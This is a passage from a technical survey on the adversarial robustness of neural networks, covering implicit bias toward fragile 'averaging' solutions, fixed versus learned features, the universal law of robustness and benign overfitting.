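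The first condition also connects the trained network to kernels. For a network of power 2, $f(x;\theta)=\tfrac12\,\theta\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)$, and substituting for $\theta$ gives

$$f(x)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i\,y_i\,\Theta(x,x_i),$$

with $\Theta$ the tangent kernel at the final weights. After very long training, the network is a kernel machine again, but its kernel is a learned one.

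### Robust networks that training does not find

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, apply these conditions to $n$ nearly orthogonal training inputs of length $\sqrt d$. They first show that a robust network exists. It has one neuron per training input, with a negative bias that keeps the neuron inactive on all other training inputs. If no inner product between two different inputs exceeds $d/2$ in absolute value, this network withstands perturbations of up to $\sqrt d/8$ at every training input.

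Their main theorem covers every stationary point of the margin problem. Let $p$ be the largest absolute inner product between two samples and $c$ the share of the smaller class. If

$$n\le\frac{d+1}{3(p+1)},$$

there is a single vector $z$, proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i$ and of length at most order $\sqrt{d/(c^2n)}$, such that moving each sample $x_i$ to $x_i-y_i z$ flips its prediction. The result holds for any width, and for any initialization from which training reaches a low enough loss.

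For exactly orthogonal samples, the main step of the proof is short. Taking the inner product of a neuron's weights with $\sum_l y_l x_l$ gives

$$w_s\cdot\sum_{l} y_l x_l = a_s\, d\sum_i\lambda_i\,\sigma_{is},$$

which has the same sign as $a_s$ or is zero. A step against $\sum_l y_l x_l$ therefore never raises the input of a neuron with a positive output weight and never lowers that of a neuron with a negative one. The rest of the proof bounds the cross terms between samples and shows that no neuron is too far below its switching point for the step to activate it.

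For random inputs, the theorem covers only about $\sqrt d$ samples, so Vardi and colleagues also ran experiments with up to $d^{1.5}$ samples, for $d$ from 100 to 1,000. A single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ still flipped the classification of every sample on the margin, and these samples made up at least 92% of the training set. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference. However, the labels in these experiments were random, so the networks could only memorise them. Both the theorem and the experiments also concern robustness on training samples.

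### A worked example

In this example, the training set consists of $k=100$ orthogonal cluster centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ of length 100 in $d=10{,}000$ dimensions, 50 for each class. Any two centres are about 141 apart, so no classifier can withstand perturbations of more than about 71 at every centre.

The averaging network has two neurons, one for each class:

$$f(x)=\frac1d\max\Big(0,\sum_{y_j=1}\mu_j\cdot x\Big)-\frac1d\max\Big(0,\sum_{y_j=-1}\mu_j\cdot x\Big).$$

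Its output at a positive centre is 1. Subtracting $0.01\sum_j y_j\mu_j$ from that centre lowers the first term from 1 to 0.5 and raises the second from 0 to 0.5, so the output is zero. A longer step in the same direction flips the prediction. The sum of 100 orthogonal vectors of length 100 has length 1,000, so the perturbation has length 10, which is $\sqrt{d/k}$.

One could instead give every centre its own neuron, $\max(0,\mu_j\cdot x/d)$. This adds little robustness, because an attacker can slightly raise the inputs of all 50 neurons of the other class, and a perturbation of 14 is enough. As in the sparse-coding model, the network becomes robust only with a threshold. If each neuron ignores values of $\mu_j\cdot x/d$ below 0.3, the attacker needs a perturbation of about 70.

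| Network, scaled to output ±1 at the centres | Smallest $\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$ | Perturbation that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per class, along the average | 0.14 | 10 |
| One neuron per centre, no threshold | 1 | 14 |
| One neuron per centre, threshold 0.3 | 43 | 70 |

Margin maximization favours small values of the quantity in the middle column. The averaging network has by far the smallest value, because one long weight vector serves 50 centres. The thresholds add a lot to this quantity here, partly because the inputs are long, so a bias adds much more than the weights it goes with. Even if we rescaled the inputs to length one, the robust network's value would be about ten times the averaging network's.

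Training may not find the smallest-norm network, because the theorem guarantees only a stationary point. When neurons have no biases, the network with one neuron per centre also satisfies the conditions for a stationary point. It is nearly as fragile, even though its neurons don't average features.

### Clusters and unseen inputs

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to test inputs. Its data come from $k$ clusters whose centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly orthogonal. Each input is a centre plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma\le1$ per coordinate, so at $\sigma=1$ the noise is as long as the centre. The training set has at least $k\ln^2 d$ samples, which is enough to include every cluster.

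They prove that every stationary point of the margin problem classifies nearly all new inputs correctly, however wide the network is. The same implicit bias that prevents harmful overfitting also makes the network fragile. A single vector proportional to $\sum_j y_j\mu_j$, of length at most order $\sqrt{d/(c^2k)}$, flips nearly all predictions on new inputs. A network with one thresholded neuron per cluster would withstand perturbations of length $\sqrt d/8$. The vector depends only on the cluster centres and their labels, so it works on every network that such training can converge to.

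The theorem applies only when the clusters are very well separated. In the worked example with orthogonal centres and $\sigma=0.01$, where the noise has a length of only about 1, the theorem allows at most 26 clusters. With 100 clusters and $\sigma=1$, the dimension would have to be about eight billion. The result of Vardi and colleagues does cover the example without noise, for up to 3,333 samples.

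### Averages after finitely many steps

Neither theorem specifies the form of the neurons, and both describe a limit that training only approaches. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that a ReLU network started from very small weights ends up close to the averaging network. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved a version of this for exactly orthogonal centres, with noise of standard deviation 1 and fixed output weights. Every neuron's weights are close to a multiple of the sum of its class's centres from about $1/\eta$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, up to a number of steps exponential in roughly $\sqrt k$. The network is then accurate on nearly all clean inputs but fails on nearly all of them under perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$.

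A rough explanation starts with the small initial weights, which make all outputs start near zero and give every sample almost the same error. The noise vectors are as long as the cluster centres, so each neuron is active on some samples from every cluster. A neuron with a positive output weight therefore moves towards all the positive centres at nearly the same speed. Li and colleagues show that the outputs on different training samples stay balanced throughout training, which prevents any one cluster from dominating.

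The theorem assumes that $d$ is at least of order $k^{10}$, but averaging also occurred in simulations with much smaller $d$. With $k=10$, $d=3072$ and 1,000 samples, each neuron had nearly equal cosines with all five centres of its class after 100 steps. The result was the same with 50,000 samples. Averaging also occurred when the centres had unequal lengths or were slightly correlated, but it depended on a small learning rate and small initial weights.

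### Finer labels as a remedy

A network can fit binary labels with neurons that average features, but training on labels for the individual clusters might prevent this. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict each input's cluster, then added up the predicted probabilities of the clusters in each class. They prove that each neuron then aligns with a single cluster centre and that the resulting binary classifier withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$, which is optimal up to a constant.

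These neurons have no thresholds, and in the worked example a perturbation of 14 fooled a network without thresholds. This case differs because the softmax exponentiates the outputs to turn them into probabilities, so the largest one dominates and many small ones no longer add up to much.

Finer labels do not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues construct a network that classifies the clusters almost perfectly but is still fragile to perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, because each neuron combines its own cluster's centre with the sum of all centres in its class. Gradient descent avoids this solution when trained with $k$ labels, so its implicit bias helps robustness in that setting, although it harms robustness with two labels.

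Li and colleagues then compared two-label and ten-label training on images. The binary tasks were to tell even from odd MNIST digits and to separate five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five. ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch with ten labels were more robust to $\ell_2$ PGD attacks on both datasets. However, Li and colleagues computed the binary prediction by adding up the raw outputs for each class instead of the probabilities. Without the softmax, the theory predicts a much smaller gain (with ten centres, a radius of $0.41\sqrt d$ instead of $0.32\sqrt d$), so the experiment supports the use of ten-label training more than it tests the theorem.

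A separate experiment tested for averaging directly by replacing the last layer of a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10 with a two-layer network and training only those two layers. With two labels, the neurons pointed about equally towards all class means on their side. With ten labels, they pointed mostly towards one. Because the clusters came from the pretrained network, this is evidence of averaging in the last layers when their inputs already form clusters. It does not show whether the layers below average anything.

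Adversarial training also separated the centres in simulations, though less cleanly than cluster labels did. It worked best with an attack radius of 40, which is close to half the distance between two centres at $d=3072$.

### A different activation function

Min and Vidal keep the two labels and change the activation function. Their polynomial ReLU network is

$$f(x)=\sum_{s=1}^m a_s\,\frac{\max(0,w_s\cdot x)^p}{\|w_s\|^{p-1}},$$

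which is an ordinary ReLU network for $p=1$. Early in training, each centre on which a neuron is active pulls on it with a strength proportional to $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between them. At $p=1$, all these pulls are equal and the neuron turns towards the average. At $p=3$, a centre with twice the cosine pulls four times as hard, so the neuron tends to turn towards whichever centre it was closest to.

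The power also suppresses small inputs, as a threshold would. In the worked example, raising the inputs of 50 opposing neurons by 0.02 each adds up to 1 if $p=1$, but squaring turns each 0.02 into 0.0004 and the total into 0.02, so spreading the attack across neurons no longer helps. For any $p\ge2$, a network with one neuron per centre withstands perturbations of up to about 71, the largest radius possible.

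Min and Vidal proved this robustness for networks that they constructed by hand. They conjectured that training finds these networks for $p\ge3$, and supported this with a partial analysis of early training. Simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions agreed closely with the conjecture. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) has since proved it for at least one such setting. The paper shows that gradient flow on a two-layer polynomial ReLU network, trained without adversarial examples, finds an optimally robust classifier for Gaussian clusters with orthonormal centres.

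The gains are harder to interpret on real data. Networks that classified MNIST digits as even or odd became more robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks as $p$ increased, and slightly more accurate for $p>1$. But their neurons did not learn the individual digits, although the theory predicts that they should. Robustness also improved on the ordinary ten-digit task, which has no hidden subclasses to separate. Min and Vidal suspect that a higher $p$ keeps the hidden representations more varied, which would be a different mechanism from the one they analysed.

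### Would a fixed kernel average too?

The neurons in these theorems turn from random directions towards class averages, so feature learning literally produces the averaging. It is less clear that feature learning also produces the fragility. Frei and colleagues point out that the linear classifier with weights $\sum_j y_j\mu_j/d$ has the same weakness, and a linear classifier has a fixed feature map.

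There appears to be no published theorem about the initial tangent kernel on these data, but the noise-free example is simple enough to work out. Inputs at right angles have a kernel value of zero under the infinite-width kernel of a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights. Kernel regression on the 100 centres therefore gives

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j\,\frac{\mu_j\cdot x}{d}\Big(1-\frac{\angle(x,\mu_j)}{\pi}\Big).$$

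At a training centre, the bracket is 1 for that centre and ½ for each of the 99 others, so the prediction is half as sensitive to each other centre as to its own. The attacker needs a perturbation of size about 19 along the same direction, $\sum_j y_j\mu_j$. For large $k$ the radius approaches $2\sqrt{d/k}$, which shrinks at the same rate as for the averaging network. In this example, most of the loss of robustness, from 71 to 19, happens without feature learning, which roughly halves the robustness that remains.

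Early stopping does not help the kernel here. All the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix are equal, so training fits all the eigenfeatures at the same speed, and the sign of the prediction does not change after training starts. This calculation leaves out the random initial slope from the lazy-training theorem.

A different fixed kernel, the Gaussian, avoids the problem. With a length scale of 20, two centres 141 apart have a similarity of $e^{-25}$, so the nearest centre determines the prediction and the attacker has to move about 71, roughly halfway to another centre, to change it. Frei and colleagues similarly note that nearest-neighbour classification is accurate and robust on tight clusters. Consistent with this, Yadav and colleagues found that Gaussian kernels with shorter length scales are more robust.

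On these data, neither fragility nor robustness requires features to change. Among fixed kernels, the tangent kernel is fragile and a narrow Gaussian kernel is robust. Among networks that learn features, the ordinary ReLU network is fragile, while those with cluster labels or a polynomial activation are robust. Fragility depends on whether many small changes, one for each centre, can add up.

### From clusters to practical networks

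The assumption that the inputs form nearly orthogonal clusters is probably the least realistic one for photographs. If CIFAR-10 images formed such clusters in pixel space, nearest-neighbour classification of raw pixels would be accurate, and it is not. Handwritten digits fit the assumption better. Min and Vidal found that after subtracting the mean image, two pictures of the same digit tend to be strongly correlated, and two of different digits only weakly or negatively.

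Averaging reduces the radius from $\sqrt{d/2}$ to $\sqrt{d/k}$, so the effect also depends on the number of clusters $k$. For ten clusters, the radius shrinks by a factor of about 2.2. A change of 4/255 per pixel is about 3% of the length of an image whose pixel values are around 0.5, and the data would need about 1,000 clusters for the averaging network to be that fragile. To explain the fragility of image classifiers, averaging has to combine many more features than there are classes. Li and colleagues make a similar conjecture, that practical networks combine many localised, meaningful features into a single fragile one, possibly in a non-linear way.

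Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, look for the clusters in a network's hidden representations instead. They assume only that these representations approximately follow a mixture of Gaussians, a much weaker assumption than orthogonal clusters of pixels. But robustness in the hidden space protects against small pixel changes only if those changes barely move the hidden representation, and this condition fails in ordinary networks.

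The proofs of fragility still apply only to two-layer networks, because they rely on each neuron acting directly on the input and contributing directly to the output. The margin theorem also covers deeper homogeneous ReLU networks, but for fragility in deeper networks there are only experiments, such as those on ResNet-18.

The need for very long training mainly affects the first two theorems. According to Li and colleagues, the distance to a stationary point can shrink as slowly as $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps. At that rate, halving the distance means squaring the number of steps, such as from a thousand to a million. Vardi and colleagues kept raising the learning rate and trained until the loss was below $10^{-30}$, far beyond ordinary practice. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) studies convergence speed from the perspective of adversarial robustness.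 The finite-time proof of averaging for orthogonal clusters does not need such long training, but it requires small initial weights and a learning rate of at most order $1/d^2$.

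## The same task learned with fixed and with learned features

Most comparisons so far changed several things at once, such as the data, the architecture or the scale of the initial weights. Dohmatob and Bietti kept the task fixed and changed only which parts of a two-layer network they trained. They also assumed unlimited training data, so neither label noise nor a small sample can affect the result.

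### One target, three ways to learn it

The inputs are standard Gaussian, and the target is a quadratic function,

$$f_*(x)=x^\top B x-\mathrm{tr}\,B,$$

where $B$ is a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\dots\ge\lambda_d\ge 0$. In the simplest version, all neurons square their inputs. The fully trained network is then $\sum_s(w_s\cdot x)^2$ plus an offset, and training moves the hidden weights $w_s$. The random features model keeps its random hidden weights and trains only the output weights. The tangent model also keeps the random $w_s$, but trains a vector $a_s$ for each neuron:

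$$f(x)=2\sum_{s=1}^m(a_s\cdot x)(w_s\cdot x)-c .$$

This is the linearized network without its random initial function.

Width and input dimension grow together at a fixed ratio $\rho=m/d$. Ghorbani and colleagues had already worked out the test errors for this task in 2019. The table gives them as fractions of the target's variance, for $\rho\le1$.

| Model | Test error |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | $1-\sum_{k\le m}\lambda_k^2\big/\sum_{k\le d}\lambda_k^2$ |
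| Tangent | $(1-\rho)^2(1-\beta)+(1-\rho)\beta$ |
| Random features | $1-\beta\rho/(1+\rho)$ |

The number $\beta=(\mathrm{tr}\,B)^2/(d\sum_k\lambda_k^2)$ measures how evenly the target depends on the input directions. It is 1 if all directions matter equally and $1/d$ if only one does. The last row assumes that the random hidden weights are equally likely to point in any direction.

A sum of $m$ squares can represent only matrices of rank at most $m$, and training finds the $m$ leading eigenvectors of $B$. The tangent model's random weights span $m$ dimensions, and the model can represent any product of two coordinates unless both lie outside that span. The random features model has only $m$ numbers to adjust, and it learns only the part of the target that is the same in all directions, however large the ratio $\rho$ is.

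Dohmatob and Bietti measure robustness by the mean squared input gradient, relative to that of the target:

$$\frac{\mathbb E\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\mathbb E\,\|\nabla f_*(x)\|^2}.$$

A higher sensitivity means a less robust model. For a very small budget $\epsilon$, the numerator times $\epsilon^2$ is the average squared change in output when an attacker picks the worst direction at each input. They prefer this measure to the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope between any two inputs, because a few rare inputs can determine that slope. For example, for a quadratic function of a single direction, the steepest slope on a ball of radius $\sqrt d$ is $\sqrt d$ times the root-mean-square gradient.

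Suppose the network has half as many neurons as inputs. The first target below depends equally on all directions, and the second depends equally on only a tenth of them.

| Model, $m/d=0.5$ | All directions: error | Sensitivity | A tenth of them: error | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Tangent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.275 | 0.725 |
| Random features | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

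On the first target, the trained network performs the same as the tangent model, because no direction is better than another. On the second, it fits the target perfectly, while both fixed-feature models do not. The features would not have to be learned, however, because drawing the random hidden weights only from the directions that matter, a tenth of the total, would reduce the random features model's error from 0.97 to 0.17.

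On the first target, Dohmatob and Bietti's published formula agrees with the table. For the tangent model on the second target, it gives a sensitivity of about 0.39, not the table's 0.725. The next calculation shows that 0.39 is inconsistent with the test error.

### Why the less accurate model looks more robust

In both columns, sensitivity is exactly one minus the error. Every model here is a quadratic form $x^\top Ax-\mathrm{tr}\,A$, and for Gaussian inputs

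$$\mathrm{Var}\,f=2\|A\|_F^2,\qquad \mathbb E\,\|\nabla f\|^2=4\|A\|_F^2,$$

where $\|A\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $A$. The mean squared gradient is therefore always twice the variance of the output. Each model is also a least-squares fit, which splits the target into the prediction and an uncorrelated remainder. A model with an error of 0.275 captures 72.5% of the target's variance, and therefore has 72.5% of its mean squared gradient.

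Dohmatob and Bietti describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but a model that has learned less is less sensitive simply because its output varies less. The function that is zero everywhere has zero sensitivity and predicts nothing. Halving the output of the perfect model reduces its sensitivity from 1 to 0.25, but the sign of the output stays the same at every input, so the same attacks still flip it.

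Robust accuracy depends on an input's distance from the decision boundary, which is roughly the size of the output divided by the length of the gradient. For every model in the table, a typical output is about 0.71 times the length of a typical gradient, so a step of length 0.71 brings a typical output to zero. At $d=3072$, this step is 1.3% of the input's length.

The target itself is just as steep, so some of these steps also change the correct answer, and a model whose output matches the target is still correct. If the correct answer is allowed to change with the input, the relevant gradient is that of the difference $f-f_*$. This difference is also a quadratic form, so its mean squared gradient, relative to the target's, equals the test error. This measure reverses the ranking. On the second target, it is 0 for the trained network, 0.275 for the tangent model and 0.97 for the random features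 model.

The gradient could not be much smaller in any regime. By the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, the mean squared gradient of any smooth function of standard Gaussian inputs is at least the variance of its output. So a predictor whose output has a standard deviation of about 1 has a root-mean-square gradient of at least about 1, whether its features were learned, random or designed by hand. Because the inputs have length about $\sqrt d$, a perturbation of relative size about $1/\sqrt d$ can change the output noticeably.

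### What is left of the initial function

A linearized network also contains the random function that it computed before training. Dohmatob and Bietti prove that keeping this initial function leaves the tangent model's test error unchanged but adds the function's own sensitivity to the model's. A lazily trained network would then keep sensitivity from its initialization that does not show up in its test error.

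The two halves of the theorem cannot both hold for a full fit to unlimited data. With random output weights $z_s$, the initial function is $\sum_s z_s(w_s\cdot x)^2$. Setting $a_s=-z_sw_s/2$ in the tangent model gives exactly the negative of this function, so a least-squares fit will cancel it. Any part that remained would raise both the test error and the sensitivity. Dohmatob and Bietti report simulations that match their theorem, using a million samples in 450 dimensions, and it is unclear how to reconcile these results with the algebra.

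The appendix gives a consistent account for random features. The initial function has no effect if the output weights train to the optimum, but if training stops early, part of that function remains and increases both error and sensitivity. With finite data, some of the initial function's slope can remain even after full training, as in kernel regression from a random start.

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) shows that no amount of training removes the initial slope when all the data lie in a linear subspace that leaves out $\ell$ directions.

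Each training step adds a combination of training inputs to a hidden weight vector. The vector's components along the missing directions therefore keep their random initial values throughout training, even if everything else about the features changes.

This slope cannot be detected from the clean data, but an attacker can use it. For inputs of length one, output weights fixed at $\pm1/\sqrt m$, and initial hidden weights with standard deviation $b$, the slope along the missing directions has length about $b\sqrt{\ell/2}$ if half of the neurons are active. With $b=1$ and $\ell=1000$, this is 22, and a step of 4.5% of the input's length is enough to cancel an output of 1. With $b=0.1$, the step has to be about ten times as long. The paper therefore recommends smaller initial weights, or a penalty on large weights, which also shrinks the untrained components. Photographs do not lie exactly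 in a subspace, but images of handwritten digits come close in one respect, because some corner pixels are black in almost every image.

This kind of fragility comes from initialization, but it can also occur outside lazy training. A network can learn all the features it needs within the subspace and still be fragile in this way.

### Experiments that vary the initialization

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, compared lazy and non-lazy training across widths, depths and initializations. Their measure of robustness is the average change in output, to first order, under a random perturbation $\delta$ from a ball of radius $\epsilon$:

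$$\mathbb E\,\big|\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta\big| .$$

A random perturbation is much weaker than an adversarial one, but networks rank in the same order under both here. For inputs of dimension $d$, the gradient's component along a random direction has an average size of about $0.8/\sqrt d$ times the gradient's length, so for fixed $d$ the measure is proportional to the average length of the gradient. Its main weakness is that it ignores the size of the output, as Dohmatob and Bietti's measure does.

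This affects the result on depth. Zhu and colleagues prove bounds for lazy training in which depth improves robustness under LeCun initialization, where the weights have variance one over the width, but harms it under He initialization, where the variance is twice as large. A ReLU layer discards about half of the signal's energy. He initialization compensates for this loss, but under LeCun initialization the signal shrinks from layer to layer, and the bound is 16 times smaller for a ten-layer network than for a two-layer one. However, the initial output shrinks along with the gradient, so an attacker needs about the same relative step to flip the output's sign. Zhu and colleagues also point out that the shrinking signal makes such deep networks hard to train.

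Their bounds predict that as width increases, sensitivity in lazy training first rises, then falls and finally levels off. Experiments on handwritten digits, with widths from 16 to 16,384 neurons, showed the predicted rise and fall.

Zhu and colleagues directly compared two-layer networks and found that the non-lazy ones had much lower sensitivity than the lazy ones. The initial weights of the non-lazy networks had a standard deviation of $1/m^2$, far below the usual value, so the two groups differed in their random initial slope as well as in the amount of feature learning. Zhu and colleagues do not report accuracy under attack.

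Their theorem for non-lazy training does not answer the question either, because it covers only an early stage of training. For a ReLU network without biases and inputs of length one, the absolute value of the output is at most the norm of the gradient with respect to the input, so the proof's bound on sensitivity also bounds the output. With 100 samples, 100,000 neurons, the initialization from the experiments and all constants set to one, that bound is below $10^{-8}$. A network with such a small output is insensitive because it has hardly started to learn the labels.

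The label "lazy" also needs care outside two-layer networks. Zhu and colleagues class a ResNet-110 with He initialization as lazy, but an ordinary ResNet with that initialization changes its kernel a great deal during training. Their lazy ResNet-110 reached 92.89% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the non-lazy version reached 92.14%, whereas the linearized image networks of Chizat and colleagues reached only about 60%. The two ResNet-110 results are therefore a comparison of two starting points for feature learning, not of fixed and learned features.

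*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) does measure accuracy under attack, for networks that classify the nodes of a graph. On Cora and Citeseer, two datasets of linked scientific papers, graph convolutional networks became more vulnerable as the scale of their initial weights grew, and the effect was stronger for larger attack budgets. This agrees with the bound that the paper derives from the size of the initial weights. Here too, the scale affects both how lazy training is and how large the random initial function is. The same confound complicates the experiment in which Wang and colleagues limited the movement of the weights.

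Some evidence about when robustness emerges in training favours a role for changing features. Humayun and colleagues found in 2024 that accuracy under attack can rise late in training, after accuracy on clean training and test data has levelled off. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports this "delayed robustness" under AutoAttack in a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits and in two language models. The rise coincides with a fall in local complexity, which measures how densely the boundaries between a network's linear pieces are packed around the data. This fall requires neurons to move their switching points, and very few do so in the kernel regime. The eigenfeatures of a fixed kernel also suggest the opposite order, with robust features learned first and fragile ones later. But these experiments do not vary laziness,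 so they cannot show that the late gain would be absent in a network with fixed features.

### How large a network must be to fit noise smoothly

With unlimited data, label noise averages out. With a finite sample, a network can memorise it, and this requires steep slopes unless the network is large. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that a two-layer network with $m$ neurons that fits $n$ random labels $\pm1$ on random inputs of length one has a Lipschitz constant $L$ of at least order $\sqrt{n/m}$. Bubeck and Sellke then proved a "universal law of robustness" for models with $p$ parameters of bounded size. Up to logarithmic factors,

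$$L\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

A two-layer network has about $md$ parameters, so the two expressions agree.

The proof uses a counting argument. On a high-dimensional sphere, the values of a fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ on random inputs stay within about $L/\sqrt d$ of their average. The probability that the function matches $n$ random labels is therefore only about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, up to constants in the exponent. A model with $p$ bounded parameters can produce roughly $e^p$ different functions, so one of them can fit the labels only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

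The bound comes from counting functions and does not depend on how training chooses among them. It therefore applies to lazy training, feature learning and adversarial training, including linear models on a fixed feature map. The only condition is that the model fits the labels with error below the noise level.

Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, extends the result to networks whose weights can be of any size. Arbitrary weights are a problem for the counting argument because they allow infinitely many settings that no finite list can approximate. The problem is real for deeper networks, since Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law. For two layers with ReLU or any other piecewise-linear activation, Shmalo's preprint, dated July 2026, proves the bound up to one logarithm:

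$$L\ge c\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n}{(m+1)\log(C\,m\,n\,d/\varepsilon)}}\qquad\text{for ReLU},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is how far the training error lies below the noise level, and $c$ and $C$ are constants.

The proof counts functions instead of weights. Each ReLU neuron creates a crease in the output along the hyperplane where it switches on. At a typical point on this hyperplane, no other neuron creates a crease, so nothing can cancel the change of slope. If the function has Lipschitz constant $L$, its slope can change by at most $2L$ across the crease, whatever weights produced it. Neurons that share a crease count only once, so Shmalo can also replace the number of neurons with the number of distinct creases, which means that adding redundant neurons doesn't help.

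About one neuron per sample is also enough for a smooth fit. Random inputs of length one are nearly orthogonal, so the neuron $2\max(0,x_i\cdot x-\tfrac12)$ equals 1 at training input $x_i$ and 0 at all the others. The sum of one such neuron per sample, each given the sign of its sample's label, fits every label but is zero at nearly every new input. The law describes how large a network must be to memorise noise without steep slopes, and on such inputs a function with a Lipschitz constant of order one is nearly constant away from the training data.

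The law is also too weak to account for the fragility of image classifiers. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and $d=3072$. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the law requires a slope of about 3.7 somewhere in a model with 11 million parameters, and only 1 in a model with 154 million. Attacks on CIFAR-10 succeed with perturbations of about 3% of the image's length, and cancelling an output of 1 over that distance requires a slope of about 33. The labels also contain little noise, and the images are far from evenly spread over a sphere.

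### Two fixed feature maps compared

The law gives a minimum that some models exceed by far. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, proved results of this kind for two models with fixed features, random features and a tangent kernel. They measure the sensitivity at a new input $z$ of length $\sqrt d$ as

$$\|z\|\,\|\nabla f(z)\| ,$$

which does not change if one rescales the inputs. They call a model robust if this number stays bounded as the dimension grows, so that an attacker has to change the input by a fixed share of its length.

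Their first theorem shows that when random features fit noisy labels, the sensitivity is at least of order $n^{1/6}$, however many neurons the model has. This holds if the activation function has a non-zero average slope and $n$ is well below $d^{1.5}$. Random features therefore never reach the bounded sensitivity that the universal law allows for large enough models. For $n$ close to $d$, the steps of the proof give a sensitivity of order $\sqrt d$, so a relative perturbation of order $1/\sqrt d$ matters, as it does for a random network.

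A rough calculation for $n\le d$ explains why more neurons don't help. As the width grows, the random features kernel settles into a fixed function with two parts. The first is proportional to $x\cdot x'/d$ and comes from the activation's average slope. The second is large only if $x$ and $x'$ are nearly identical. The model fits the noise mainly with the second part, using a coefficient $c_i$ of order one for each training input $x_i$. The same coefficients multiply the first part, which adds the slope $\sum_i c_ix_i/d$ everywhere. This sum of $n$ random vectors has a length of about $\sqrt{n/d}$, and multiplying it by $\|z\|=\sqrt d$ gives a sensitivity of order $\sqrt n$, which doesn't depend on the width.

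The second theorem is about the tangent kernel of a two-layer network with an even activation ($\varphi(-t)=\varphi(t)$). Bombari and colleagues start the network with paired neurons so that its initial output is zero. If $m$ is at least of order $n$ and at most of order $d$, sensitivity is at most of order $\log m\,\sqrt{nd/p}$, which matches the universal law up to the logarithm.

Feature learning cannot explain this difference, because neither model learns features. The two theorems also use different activations, and the experiments suggest that the activation matters more than the choice between random and tangent features. With $t^2$ as the activation, sensitivity kept falling as either model grew. With tanh, which has a non-zero average slope, sensitivity levelled off in both models, and in the tangent model it settled at about ten times the value for $t^2$. The gap also appeared on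 pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Even activations have a drawback that the theorem does not cover. They make every tangent feature even, so the model gives $x$ and $-x$ the same output and cannot learn a simple linear rule. More generally, for Gaussian inputs, a sensitivity of order one implies gradients of order $1/\sqrt d$, so by the Gaussian Poincaré inequality the output varies by only about $1/\sqrt d$ over new inputs. The "robust" tangent model has memorised its training labels and predicts almost the same value everywhere else. Using the sign of its output as a class label would either give nearly all new inputs the same label or let small perturbations flip the label of most of them.

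Both theorems are therefore mainly about how fitting noise affects predictions on new inputs. They are less informative about classifiers that are accurate on new data, which is the case where adversarial examples are surprising.

### The harm from benign overfitting

In benign overfitting, a model fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and still predicts new inputs about as well as if it had ignored them. It can do this by changing its prediction only in a small region around each mislabelled training input. New inputs rarely fall into these regions, but an attacker can move them there. Sanyal and colleagues drew attention to this vulnerability in 2021.

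The 100 orthogonal clusters from the averaging example show how large it can be. A robust classifier for these clusters withstands perturbations of about 70. Suppose we add Gaussian noise of length 1 to each input, draw 10,000 training samples, and flip 5% of the labels at random. Each cluster then has about 100 samples, and more than 99% of clusters contain at least one with the wrong label.

Two inputs from the same cluster are about 1.4 apart. An attacker can fool a classifier that fits all the training labels by moving a new input about 1.4, to the nearest mislabelled training sample in its cluster. The classifier gives the wrong label there because it fits that sample's label. Clean accuracy can still be perfect, because new inputs almost never fall closer than about 1.4 to a training sample.

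This argument assumes only that the model fits the labels. The narrow Gaussian kernel, the networks with a polynomial activation and the networks trained on cluster labels were all robust on clean data of this kind. If any of them fitted the flipped labels exactly, its robust radius would fall from about 70 to at most 1.4, below the averaging network's 10. Stopping training before the model fits the wrong labels, or penalising large weights, can prevent this in either regime.

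Models can also be fragile without noise. Allen-Zhu and Li's network is fragile after training on unlimited clean data. Donhauser and colleagues found that in linear models, whose features are fixed, fitting the training data exactly can hurt robustness even without label noise.

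## Two explanations of learning from mislabelled adversarial examples

Fitting a few wrong labels can make a network easier to fool, but a network can also learn to classify correctly from a training set in which almost every label is wrong, if the inputs are adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues showed this in 2019, and it is the main evidence for their view that adversarial perturbations contain features of the target class.

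They first train a network normally. For each training image, they pick a target class, perturb the image slightly until the network assigns it to that class, and label the result with the target. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. A picture of a frog might be labelled "horse", for example. They then train a second network from scratch on this set alone and test it on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

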